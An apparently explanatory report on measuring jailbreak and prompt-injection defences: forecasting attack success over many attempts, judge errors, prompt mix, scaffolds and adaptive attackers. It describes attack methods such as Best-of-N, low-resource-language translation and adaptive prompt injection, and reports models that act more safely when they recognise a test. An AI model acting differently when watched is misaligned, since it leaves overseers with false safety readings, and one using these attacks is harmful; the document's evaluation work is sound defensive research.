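All of these methods assume that each attempt is an independent draw with the same p. This assumption can fail even without a clever attacker. If 100 attempts consist of 10 rewordings with 10 responses each, the responses to one rewording tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator therefore learns less than from 100 independent attempts, and the success rate of an attacker who uses a new rewording every time will follow a different curve.

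An attacker who learns from earlier attempts raises p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. Suppose p is 1% for the first ten attempts, 2% for the next ten and so on, reaching 10% for the last ten of a hundred. A forecast based on the 1% rate would give a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the true chance is 99.7%. If attackers learn faster against one defence than against another, the ranking can reverse, and nobody could predict this from independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attackers from their method, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt.

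Evaluators can get around this by treating a whole attack as a single attempt. If an automated attacker searches for 50 rounds and then starts again from scratch, its runs are independent, even though the rounds within each run are related. Evaluators can then apply the same formulas to the number of runs. Each attempt takes more compute, and the method doesn't cover an attacker who learns from one run to the next.

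Providers can also cut an attack short by suspending the account. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a suspension with probability s. The chance that the attacker succeeds on a prompt before losing the account is:

p ÷ (p + s − p·s)

The forecasts above don't account for suspensions, which can change the ranking. Defence A, as before, fails on 2% of attempts at every prompt, while Defence B always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the others. With no suspensions, a persistent attacker eventually breaks every prompt under A and only 10% under B. If 25% of failed attempts lead to a suspension, the attacker breaks 7.5% of prompts under A and still 10% under B, so A is better. The order changes at a suspension rate of about 18%. An attacker with two accounts breaks 14.5% of prompts under A even at the 25% rate, which makes B better again.

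### Forecasts for a different set of prompts

The fitted α and β depend on the set of prompts as much as on the defence. The SABER paper warns that both may change when the requests come from a different distribution, which would change every forecast based on them. Forecasts for new prompts from the same source are much more reliable. Biroli fitted each formula to a random half of the 400 prompts and predicted the unbroken share in the other half, using the stricter labels for harmful responses. The Beta distribution's predictions were off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, and those from Biroli's own formula by a factor of less than 1.2.

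If a defence is trained to refuse requests about weapons, p may be near zero for many weapons prompts, while many fraud prompts succeed after a few tries. Its α on a benchmark containing both depends on the proportion of each. An evaluator who expects attackers to concentrate on one subject should therefore fit the curve only on prompts about that subject, even if having fewer prompts widens the error ranges.

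## What else can reverse a ranking and look like an effect of sample size?

A large test usually differs from a small one in more than size. An evaluator who scales up may also switch to a cheaper judge, take prompts from a new source or raise the temperature so that repeated answers vary. If two defences then swap places, those changes may be the cause instead of the larger sample.

Adding test prompts can't correct for such changes. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, explain why with a formula for how reliably a leaderboard ranks the models behind AI agents. Without one further term, it is:

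reliability = V ÷ (V + T ÷ number of tasks + S ÷ number of scaffolds)

A scaffold is the software through which a model uses tools and acts. V is the variance from real differences between models. T is the variance that arises because models do better on some tasks than others, and S is the same for scaffolds. If V is 4, T is 100 and S is 2, the reliability is 0.50 with 50 tasks and one scaffold. With 5,000 tasks it is 0.66, and more tasks cannot raise it above 0.67 unless the evaluator adds a second scaffold. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Those benchmarks measure ability, but the arithmetic also applies to safety tests and to anything else a test holds constant, including its judge.

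### A judge that errs more on one defence

A judge can miss a real success or count a harmless answer as a success. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts. Let α now stand for the true success rate, not the exponent in the forecasting formulas. With one attempt per prompt:

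expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, both with α at 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, yet the first system scores 46% on average and the second 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A larger test would make this false gap of 14 points look more certain. With 5,000 prompts per system, it would be about 14 standard errors.

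If the judge's TPR and FPR had been the same on both defences, the better defence would still have had the lower expected ASR. The expected gap would have been the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, which makes a chance reversal more likely.

Judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so for other models. Some defences could also cause uneven errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that the Circuit Breakers defence trains models to produce meaningless text when they encounter unsafe content, which may cause more judging errors. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count an attack that produced such text as successful.

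An evaluator can check for uneven errors by having people label a random sample of answers from each defence, then calculating TPR and FPR for each defence separately. Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this returns 50% both times. If a reversal disappears after the correction, the judge caused it.

### How false positives accumulate

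With repeated attempts, a prompt counts as broken if the judge flags any of the answers. Suppose a defence is perfectly safe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. If these errors are independent, the judge marks 1 − 0.99^k of the prompts as broken after k attempts. That is 1% with one attempt, 39.5% with 50 (an illustration from Nguyen and colleagues) and 63% with 100. Missed successes matter less as attempts increase. A judge that misses half of them halves the measured success rate per attempt, so a prompt needs more attempts to count as broken but usually still does.

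Two defences can therefore show a false crossing if the judge misgrades their answers at different rates. Suppose Defence C always fails on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, and Defence D always fails on 5% and never on the rest. The judge catches every successful attack, but it wrongly flags 0.1% of C's safe answers and 1% of D's, perhaps because D's refusals include long explanations.

| Attempts per prompt | Defence C: true, measured ASR | Defence D: true, measured ASR | D's measured advantage (points) |
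|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 10.1% | 5%, 6.0% | +4 |
| 10 | 10%, 10.9% | 5%, 14.1% | −3 |
| 100 | 10%, 18.6% | 5%, 65.2% | −47 |

The measured curves cross by the sixth attempt, although the true curves never meet. Testing more prompts would not remove the false crossing, and making more attempts per prompt would widen the gap after it. Readers can't detect the problem from the shape of the curves either, because Defence A from the earlier example, which fails on 2% of attempts at every prompt, has the same budget curve as a perfectly safe defence whose answers the judge wrongly flags 2% of the time.

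False positives accumulate more slowly as k grows if they are concentrated on a few prompts. If the judge always misclassifies the answers to 1% of prompts and never misclassifies the others, it miscounts 1% of prompts at any k. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how common the errors are and how they are spread across prompts.

If false positives are independent across attempts, the FPR must be about 0.05% or less to keep the share of wrongly marked prompts below 5% at 100 attempts. By the 3 ÷ m rule, confirming this would take about 6,000 safe answers from each defence with no false positives. It usually takes less work to have people read the flagged answers and count a prompt as broken only when they confirm a success. A crossing that remains after this check is not caused by false positives.

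*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence that the problem is common. It reports human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts and its description of the ratings support the lower figure.) In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N ranked first before the judge's errors were corrected and last afterward. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request, so the judge has many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

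The correction multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. This is correct if each request counted as broken has only one flagged answer. But at 20% precision, ten independent flagged answers would include at least one truly harmful answer 89% of the time, so the correction may have lowered Best-of-N's ASR too much. For the same reason, the researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

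They also found that four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced set of these answers. That result exaggerates how badly judges do overall, because the set included only answers the first judge had flagged, which excluded most plain refusals, and those are easy to recognise. But the flagged answers are the ones that decide ASR@k when k is large.

### One attack ranked first and last

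Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no listed refusal phrase. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which also rates how specific and convincing an answer is. One attack translates each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translates the answers back into English.

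| Judge | Translation attack on three models (rank among eight) | Unmodified requests to Llama 2, one answer each | Unmodified requests to Llama 2, 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% (first) | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% (first) | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.7% (last) | 0% | 50% |

The drop from first place to last is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 requests per model. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help the attacker.

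The last two columns show how the judges' disagreement grew with attempts. With one answer per request, all three judges gave Llama 2 a perfect score, but with 100 they differed by as much as 50 points. If 5% of answers to each request lacked a refusal phrase, keyword matching would probably find few or no successes with one answer to each of 50 requests, but it would mark over 99% of requests as broken within 100 attempts. Judges may therefore disagree widely on a large test even if they agreed on a small one.

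Qwen3-30B's low rates in the table may be wrong, and nobody has validated it for this task. Averaged over all eight attacks and three models, it was less strict than the classifier, giving an ASR of 26.8% compared with 20.0%. Two of the attacks also used Qwen3-30B to write prompts or choose among them. One of these, a persuasion-based attack, ranked first under Qwen3-30B at 52.7% but scored only 6.7% with the classifier. An attack may score well partly because the attacker and the judge are the same model.

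### Judge wording and scoring rules

The wording of a judge's instructions can change a ranking. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With each version, the judge scored the same answers from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version.

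The order changed much less than the rates. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The average was 0.89, so two versions disagreed on average about fewer than one of the 15 pairs. DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe model and MiniMax M2 remained the safest or close to it, while models in between swapped places.

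Zhang's figures for individual pairs sound more alarming because Zhang counted a reversal whenever any two of the 12 versions ordered the two models differently. By that measure, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the ranked models, reversed in 84% of resamples. In the actual results, Sonnet had the lower rate under nine versions, the two models tied under one, and GLM-5 had the lower rate under two, by 0.2 and 1.8 points. A different set of 400 requests could easily have removed those two reversals.

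Much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the set. The average rate of harmful answers to these requests changed by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category's rate changed by more than 5.4. An evaluator could make the ranking more stable by defining harm more precisely for these requests or by ranking the models without them.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the prompt sets of five safety benchmarks from their scorers and tested 13 open models on every combination. A scorer is the judge model with its instructions and its threshold for harm. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that answer. Changing the scorer moved the measured rates more (a typical standard deviation of 15.5 points) than changing the prompts did (9.9 points). The researchers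 call this difference suggestive because they tested so few models.

Again, the highest- and lowest-ranked models mostly kept their places. A middle-ranked model fine-tuned for finance moved the most. Its best and worst ranks over 20 combinations were nine places apart, and the standard deviation of its rank was 2.6. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left one scorer out of the rankings because it marked 97.4% of the answers to its own benchmark's prompts as unsafe. Other scorers marked between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe.

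More prompts can make each scorer's ranking more precise, but they cannot make two scorers agree if they define harm differently. If the ranking changed between a small and a large test that used different scorers, the evaluator can rescore the small test's saved answers with the large test's scorer. If this changes the small test's ranking, the scorer caused that change, since the prompts and answers stayed the same.

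### Which prompts the test contains

A larger prompt set often has a different mix of subjects. Suppose one defence lets through 10% of fraud requests and 30% of weapons requests, while a rival lets through 20% and 15%. On a small test with 40 fraud requests and 10 weapons requests, the first defence lets through 14% overall and the rival 19%. On a test with 2,500 of each, the first lets through 20% and the rival 17.5%, so the ranking reverses even though both results are correct for their own mix.

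To check whether the mix of subjects or the number of prompts caused the reversal, the evaluator can calculate each defence's ASR by subject in the large test and weight the results by the small test's proportions. Here that restores the original order, so the mix caused the reversal. Adding more prompts in the new proportions would only confirm the new order. The evaluator has to decide which mix better resembles the requests attackers will send.

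Some test prompts don't measure safety at all. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, which included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. They found that of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. On such a set, a defence that refuses anything on a sensitive subject would beat one that refuses more selectively, and adding prompts from the same source would not change that. The most direct check is to read the prompts that the two defences handle differently.

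Prompts can also be too easy. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the Anthropic Red Team safety set. Their order therefore depends on the few prompts that some of them fail. A larger sample does help here, because it includes more of those prompts. Harder prompts would separate the models in fewer tests, but the ranking would then describe safety on hard prompts, which may differ from safety on ordinary ones.

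### Decoding settings and scaffolds

Evaluators often change the temperature when they increase the number of attempts (k), because greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer each time. An effect of temperature can then look like an effect of k. This may have happened in the third test of VibeThinker-3B.

Temperature must have caused one reversal in Larsen's results. Each model answered every request five times at each temperature, and Larsen counted the requests whose answers did not all get the same label. Llama 3.1 8B was more consistent than Qwen3 8B at temperature zero, with mixed labels on 5.1% of requests compared with 12.0%, but less consistent at temperature 1.0, with 23.6% compared with 18.4%. Both gaps are larger than two standard errors, and the numbers of requests and answers were the same at both temperatures. A ranking by ASR need not reverse when a ranking by consistency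 does.

The evaluator can find the cause by calculating ASR@1 from the large test alone. If the ranking is already reversed at one attempt under the new settings, the additional attempts did not cause the reversal. Testing more prompts would not remove the difference, because each temperature gives the system a different true ASR. The relevant setting is the one the product uses, or the worst one available if attackers can choose it.

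Scaffolds can have even larger effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the results. Map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. The gap between the two models therefore changed by 35.6 points, which could be enough to reverse most rankings.

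The scaffold had removed the answer options from most of the calls, which turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions. Different judges scored the two versions, so the gap includes any difference between the judges. An evaluator can rule out such causes by running the small test's questions through the large test's scaffold and comparing the inputs the model receives.

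### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave more safely when it recognises a test. If some models do this more than others, their ranking in the test can differ from their ranking in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 HarmBench requests to 35 open models in several framings. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. When a keyword judge scored the answers, the drop was only half a percentage point.

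Telling the models that the situation was real lowered compliance further, to 12.2%. The lower rate under the grader framing may therefore come more from general caution than from recognizing a test. The effect also varied greatly between models, with drops of up to 44.3 points under these two framings. A ranking could therefore depend on which framing the evaluator used.

Studies differ on whether mentioning a test in its reasoning changes a model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such mentions had little causal effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that they raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on the benchmark FORTRESS. The review also describes models that were trained on documents about how evaluations work and then scored as safer, though they never mentioned a test.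 An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a model hasn't recognised a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

Recognizing a test can also make a model less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. If a large set of prompts built from one template looks like an ability test and a small handwritten set doesn't, that difference could change the models' ranking.

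The evaluator can look for such an effect by varying only how much the test resembles ordinary use and keeping the requests, attempts and judge the same. Several realistic versions are better than one, because a single rewording may change the answers for unrelated reasons.

Taking a larger sample from one recognisable test would not help. Suppose a model recognises the test in 90% of attempts and then always refuses, but complies in half of the others. Its chance of complying in the test is 5% per attempt on every prompt, so it ranks as safer than a rival with a 10% chance at every number of attempts. In ordinary use, where the model never suspects a test, its chance of complying is 50%, and the rival, still at 10%, is much safer.

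## How can a small safety comparison be tested before it is trusted?

An evaluator who keeps the judge, prompts and settings the same can still rank two defences in the wrong order, because every test stops after a limited number of prompts and attempts. The evaluator can check part of this risk with existing data by setting aside the later attempts, predicting from the early ones which defence will be ahead, and checking the prediction against the later results.

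### Recording both defences

The evaluator sends the same m prompts through both defences, k₀ times each, and saves the outcome of every attempt. Many evaluations save only whether each prompt ever succeeded, which is not enough here. The evaluator then uses the exact formula to calculate ASR@k from the full record for every k up to k₀, and plots the difference in ASR@k between the two defences against k.

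The evaluator can add an uncertainty band to the curve by resampling the prompts. In each round, the evaluator draws m prompts at random from the original m, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole curve from both defences' records for the prompts drawn. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results at each k form the band.

The table uses invented data. Two defences, E and F, each face 200 prompts with 100 attempts per prompt. E's values of p follow a Beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 49, and F's follow one with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. F almost never fails (p is below 0.1%) on about half of the prompts, while E's p is that low on only 5% of them. The intervals assume that the two defences fail independently of each other.

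| Attempts per prompt | Defence E | Defence F | E's advantage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | +8.0 | +5 to +11 |
| 10 | 16.9% | 26.0% | +9.1 | +3 to +15 |
| 25 | 33.8% | 32.3% | −1.5 | −9 to +6 |
| 50 | 50.5% | 36.8% | −13.7 | −22 to −5 |
| 100 | 67.1% | 41.0% | −26.1 | −36 to −17 |

Each of these intervals applies to only one row. To claim a reversal, the evaluator needs a somewhat wider band that covers the whole curve, like the one Yang used for mathematics tests. E's lead at one attempt and F's lead at 100 attempts are each more than five standard errors, so the reversal would still hold with the wider band.

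### Hiding the later attempts

Suppose the evaluator had stopped after ten attempts per prompt. E was ahead by 9 points, and its lead had grown slightly since the first attempt. The simplest prediction is that E would still be ahead after more attempts.

The evaluator can instead use the same ten attempts to make a forecast, fitting a distribution of p to each defence's early results and predicting ASR@90, because 90 attempts remain hidden. Say the forecasts are 70% for E and 38% for F. The evaluator then uncovers attempts 11 to 100 and finds 64.7% for E and 40.4% for F. The forecasts missed both rates by a few points but, unlike the "no change" rule, put the defences in the right order.

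The check should use only the hidden attempts. If the evaluator compared the forecast with ASR@100 from the full record, the first ten attempts would be included in both, and an early run of luck would make the forecast look better than it was. When attempts are independent, the evaluator can also repeat the exercise with other random sets of ten. This makes the result depend less on which ten were chosen, but the evaluator has still tested only one pair of defences.

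### Scoring predictions over many pairs

One correct prediction proves little, since a coin flip would be right half the time. The evaluator should test each rule on many pairs of defences and count the share whose order it predicts correctly. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this share decision accuracy in *DataDecide*. They used it to test whether small language models can show which of 25 text collections would produce the best large model.

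The ranking at one small model size put about 80% of the pairs in the right order. None of the eight extrapolation methods tested did better with the same amount of compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also scores its predictions by the share of pairs ordered correctly.

The "no change" rule can be much harder to beat than that. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models as coding agents on 212 tasks that each contained a security risk. They ran every task four times with each scaffold and published the attack success rate for one to four runs. Of the 55 pairs of models, only GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max changed order between one run and four, so the rule is right for 54 of the 55 pairs.

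GPT-5.5's harm rate rose from 59.9% for one run to 67.4% for four, while Qwen3.7-Max's rose from 59.0% to 73.8%. Qwen3.7-Max was less consistent, doing harm in some but not all of the four runs in 30% of the combinations of task and scaffold, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. A Beta distribution fitted to the published rates for one and two runs gives four-run rates of 67.5% and 73.5%, almost exactly those measured. However, this is not a hold-out test, because the two-run rates average over all four runs and the models had already changed order by the second run. The 0.9-point gap at one run is also too small to establish which model was ahead.

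*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) provides a case where a trend would have predicted the result better than the simple rule. It compared two ways of choosing an attack as the attacker's number of trial probes grew. On Qwen 3.8, the defence-aware way trailed by 0.016 (on a risk scale from 0 to 1) with 4 probes and by 0.002 with 8, then led by 0.007 with 16. A line through the first two gaps would have predicted the reversal. However, this is only one case, with very small risks, and the same kind of line wrongly predicted a crossing for the cancer-detecting networks that Eve and colleagues tested.

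A forecasting method is more accurate than predicting no change only if it predicts more real reversals than false ones. For example, a hypothetical set of 20 defences forms 190 pairs. If 20 pairs change order after the tenth attempt, the "no change" rule is right on 170. A method that predicts 12 of those reversals, plus 8 that never happen, is right on 174. The two rules disagree on 20 pairs, and a 12–8 split could easily be due to chance. The evidence is even weaker because some pairs share defences and so aren't independent.

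The evaluator should also record how many points each mistake would lose. Choosing E when the attacker has 90 attempts loses 24 points, while choosing wrongly between two nearly equal defences loses almost none.

No published study appears to have run this test on safety defences. Jones and colleagues came closest, but they predicted the order of two sources of attacks, not defences. The SABER study and Kazdan and colleagues held back later attempts and predicted individual curves, but did not score the order of defences. Researchers still lack a public record of every attempt against a few dozen defences, using the same prompts for each and continuing to hundreds of attempts.

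### Three possible verdicts

Before looking at the results, the evaluator should write down the range of attempts that matters, based on attackers' resources and the provider's limits. The same data can support different conclusions for different ranges, as E and F show.

| Verdict | What the data must show | Range in which E and F meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Order stable | The band stays on one side of zero over the whole range | 1 to 10 attempts |
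| Order reverses | The band is clearly above zero at one point in the range and clearly below it at another | 1 to 100 attempts |
| Not resolved | Neither of the above | 1 to 25 attempts |

If the range ends at ten attempts, a buyer can choose E. If it ends at 100, the buyer has to decide whether occasional or persistent attackers matter more. If it ends at 25, the data don't show whether F has caught up, and the evaluator needs more prompts. But if the band lies entirely within, say, 3 points of zero, more prompts may not be worth the cost, and the buyer can choose on price or convenience.

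Many published comparisons should probably be labelled "not resolved". *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on what AI agents store in memory, resampled its test cases and found that the intervals for lightweight defences often overlapped heavily with those for no defence, which it describes as limited evidence of consistent improvement. However, checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a conservative test, and intervals for the paired differences might have distinguished some of these defences from no defence.

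Comparing interventions at more attempts than were recorded requires a forecast, and the verdict is only as reliable as the forecasting method's record at predicting attempts hidden from it. A method's success at predicting 90 attempts from 10 is weak evidence that it can predict 10,000 from 100.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and attempts

With 10,000 attempts per defence, an evaluator could try 1,000 prompts ten times each or 100 prompts a hundred times each.

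The error in ASR@1 comes from variance between prompts (the spread of p) and variance within prompts (the average of p(1 − p)). Testing more prompts reduces the error from both, while making more attempts per prompt reduces only the error from within-prompt variance. The table shows the effect for the invented defences, with the corresponding standard errors for larger k.

| Standard error of E's advantage (points) | 1,000 prompts, 10 attempts | 100 prompts, 100 attempts |
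|---|---|---|
| At 1 attempt | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| At 10 attempts | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| At 100 attempts | Forecast only | 6.8 |

The wide design is better wherever it can provide a measurement, but only the deep design can show the reversal. At 100 attempts, the deep design's 26-point gap is nearly four times its standard error.

Depth also improves estimates of the low values of p that determine the order at large k. One success in 10 attempts is compatible with any p from about 0.3% to 45%. One success in 100 narrows this to between 0.03% and 5%. With the wide design, an evaluator can still estimate the shape of a Beta distribution well, but can hardly distinguish prompts that a filter always blocks from ones that get through after a few hundred attempts.

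A mixed design avoids choosing between many prompts and many attempts per prompt. The evaluator could try 500 prompts ten times each and give a random 50 of them another 100 attempts, for the same total of 10,000 attempts. The 500 prompts would show how the interventions rank at up to ten attempts, and the 50 would show whether forecasts from those ten attempts are accurate.

New prompts also cost something, because somebody has to write and check them. If one prompt costs as much as c attempts, the cheapest way to measure ASR@1 to a given precision uses:

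k₀ = √(c × within-prompt variance ÷ between-prompt variance)

At c = 100, this gives 10 attempts per prompt for F and about 71 for E. E's results are much the same on every prompt, so there is little reason to add new ones.

### Stopping early and choosing the next prompt

An evaluator who checks the results after every prompt may want to stop once one defence is clearly ahead. Ordinary 95% intervals don't allow this, because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. With enough checks, chance will eventually make one of two equal defences look better. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. The evaluator can then stop at any time without raising the error rate.

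One way to build such a sequence is to treat the test as a series of bets, which also works for comparing two defences, A and B. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever a prompt gets past only B, and halves it whenever a prompt gets past only A. If the defences are equally good, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The evaluator also keeps a second stake with the two rules swapped. If the evaluator stops and declares a winner when either stake reaches 40, the chance of declaring one between equally good defences is at most 5%.

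In the earlier example, where 5% of requests got past only A and 15% got past only B, this test takes roughly 150 prompts on average, about as many as the fixed-size test. It needs fewer when the gap is larger than expected. If 25% of requests got past only B, it would end after about 60.

Other methods reduce the number of attempts by choosing which prompt to try next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a running estimate of p for every prompt, with its uncertainty, and picks the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a chosen threshold. This count is relevant because the share of prompts above each threshold determines whether two budget curves can cross. The method needed 43–44% fewer answers on two benchmarks for AI agents.

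On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the method saved almost nothing because GPT-4o mini refused nearly all of them in the same way. It would probably also save little when testing defences that rarely fail, at least until some attempts to break them succeed. Hsu and Shekhar also found that choosing questions at random sometimes beat their more complex rules.

Which prompts should get extra attempts depends on the metric. For ASR@1, extra attempts are most useful on prompts where p is near 50%, since those results vary most. Concentrating attempts there may give almost no information about ASR@1,000, which depends on prompts that rarely succeed. Kazdan and colleagues' rule of favouring prompts that rarely succeed brought large gains on some simulated data, but they could not isolate its benefit on their real datasets.

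Two related methods reduce the number of model answers or judge calls needed. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts how many answers a model will give before an unsafe one, and tests prompts less often when they are expected to need more answers. A prompt expected to need four times as many answers gets half the chance of selection. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, send repeated judge calls to the answers whose scores vary most. They tested this on ratings of summaries and of helpfulness, so it is unknown how many calls it would save on harmful answers.

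### When the axis is training examples

The hold-out test also works for defences that learn from data, but it takes more work because researchers must train a separate filter for each amount of training data. When the number of attempts varies instead, one record of 100 attempts already contains the results for every smaller number.

An evaluator could build two types of filter from 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, using five different training sets at each size, and test all 40 filters on the same prompts with the same number of attempts. The evaluator then hides the results at 3,000, fits a learning curve for each type to the three smaller sizes and predicts which type will lead at the hidden size. This prediction has to be more accurate than assuming that the leader at 1,000 stays ahead. To compute the uncertainty band, the evaluator has to resample training sets as well as prompts.

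When labelled data are scarce, the evaluator can randomly split them into training and test sets, build and score the filter, and repeat with new splits. Eve and colleagues found that averaging 20 such splits reduced test noise as much as making the test set up to about 11 times larger. They also describe an older method called racing, which stops testing a candidate once it is almost certainly worse than a rival. Racing is safe at the largest training size, but at a small size it could discard the filter that would have won with more training data.

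Magnusson and colleagues also found that, on several benchmarks, small models predicted the winner better when scored on the probability of the correct answer instead of the number of right and wrong answers. A developer could similarly score the probability of a harmful answer, if the system reveals it. The study's 80% figure shouldn't be applied to safety filters, however, because model size and the amount of text grew together in that study.

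### If attackers adapt

These comparisons all use one fixed attack, but real attackers change theirs when it fails. The ranking under a fixed attack may therefore be wrong, however many attempts the evaluator records. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives an example with 300 requests to Llama-3.1-8B and two simple defences. The self-reminder tells the model to behave safely, and spotlighting tells it to treat part of the prompt as data rather than instructions.

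| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% |

The fixed test could not distinguish the two defences, so this is a difference that the test missed more than an established reversal in ranking. A buyer who relied on the fixed test could still have chosen the defence that was almost twice as easy to break. The paper suggests that an attacker with several attempts can persuade the model to stop treating text as data, while a plain safety duty gives the attacker less to argue against.

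*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. When nearly every request gets through every defence, the defences' ranking under the original attacks has little practical use.

The procedure can work with adaptive attackers if the evaluator counts each complete run of an adaptive attack as one attempt and puts equal effort into tuning the attacks on each defence. The evaluator must keep the rounds within a run in order, because later rounds depend on earlier ones and the formula for random groups of attempts no longer applies. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows a similar principle by using an attacker who knows each defence. It also names the one defence for which the researchers lacked the resources to run an adaptive attack.

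The test should include fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, sometimes measured a lower attack success rate with its adaptive search than with a plain fixed instruction. A real attacker could use either, so the evaluator should run the same set of attacks against each defence and count a target as broken if any of them succeeded.

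Adaptive runs take a lot of resources, so small samples are again a problem. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used only 40 cases per model for its adaptive comparison because running every attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some of the defences that had looked strongest under fixed attacks. At a 50% success rate, the standard error on 40 cases is about 8 points, which is small enough to distinguish a broken defence from a sound one but too large to rank two similar ones.
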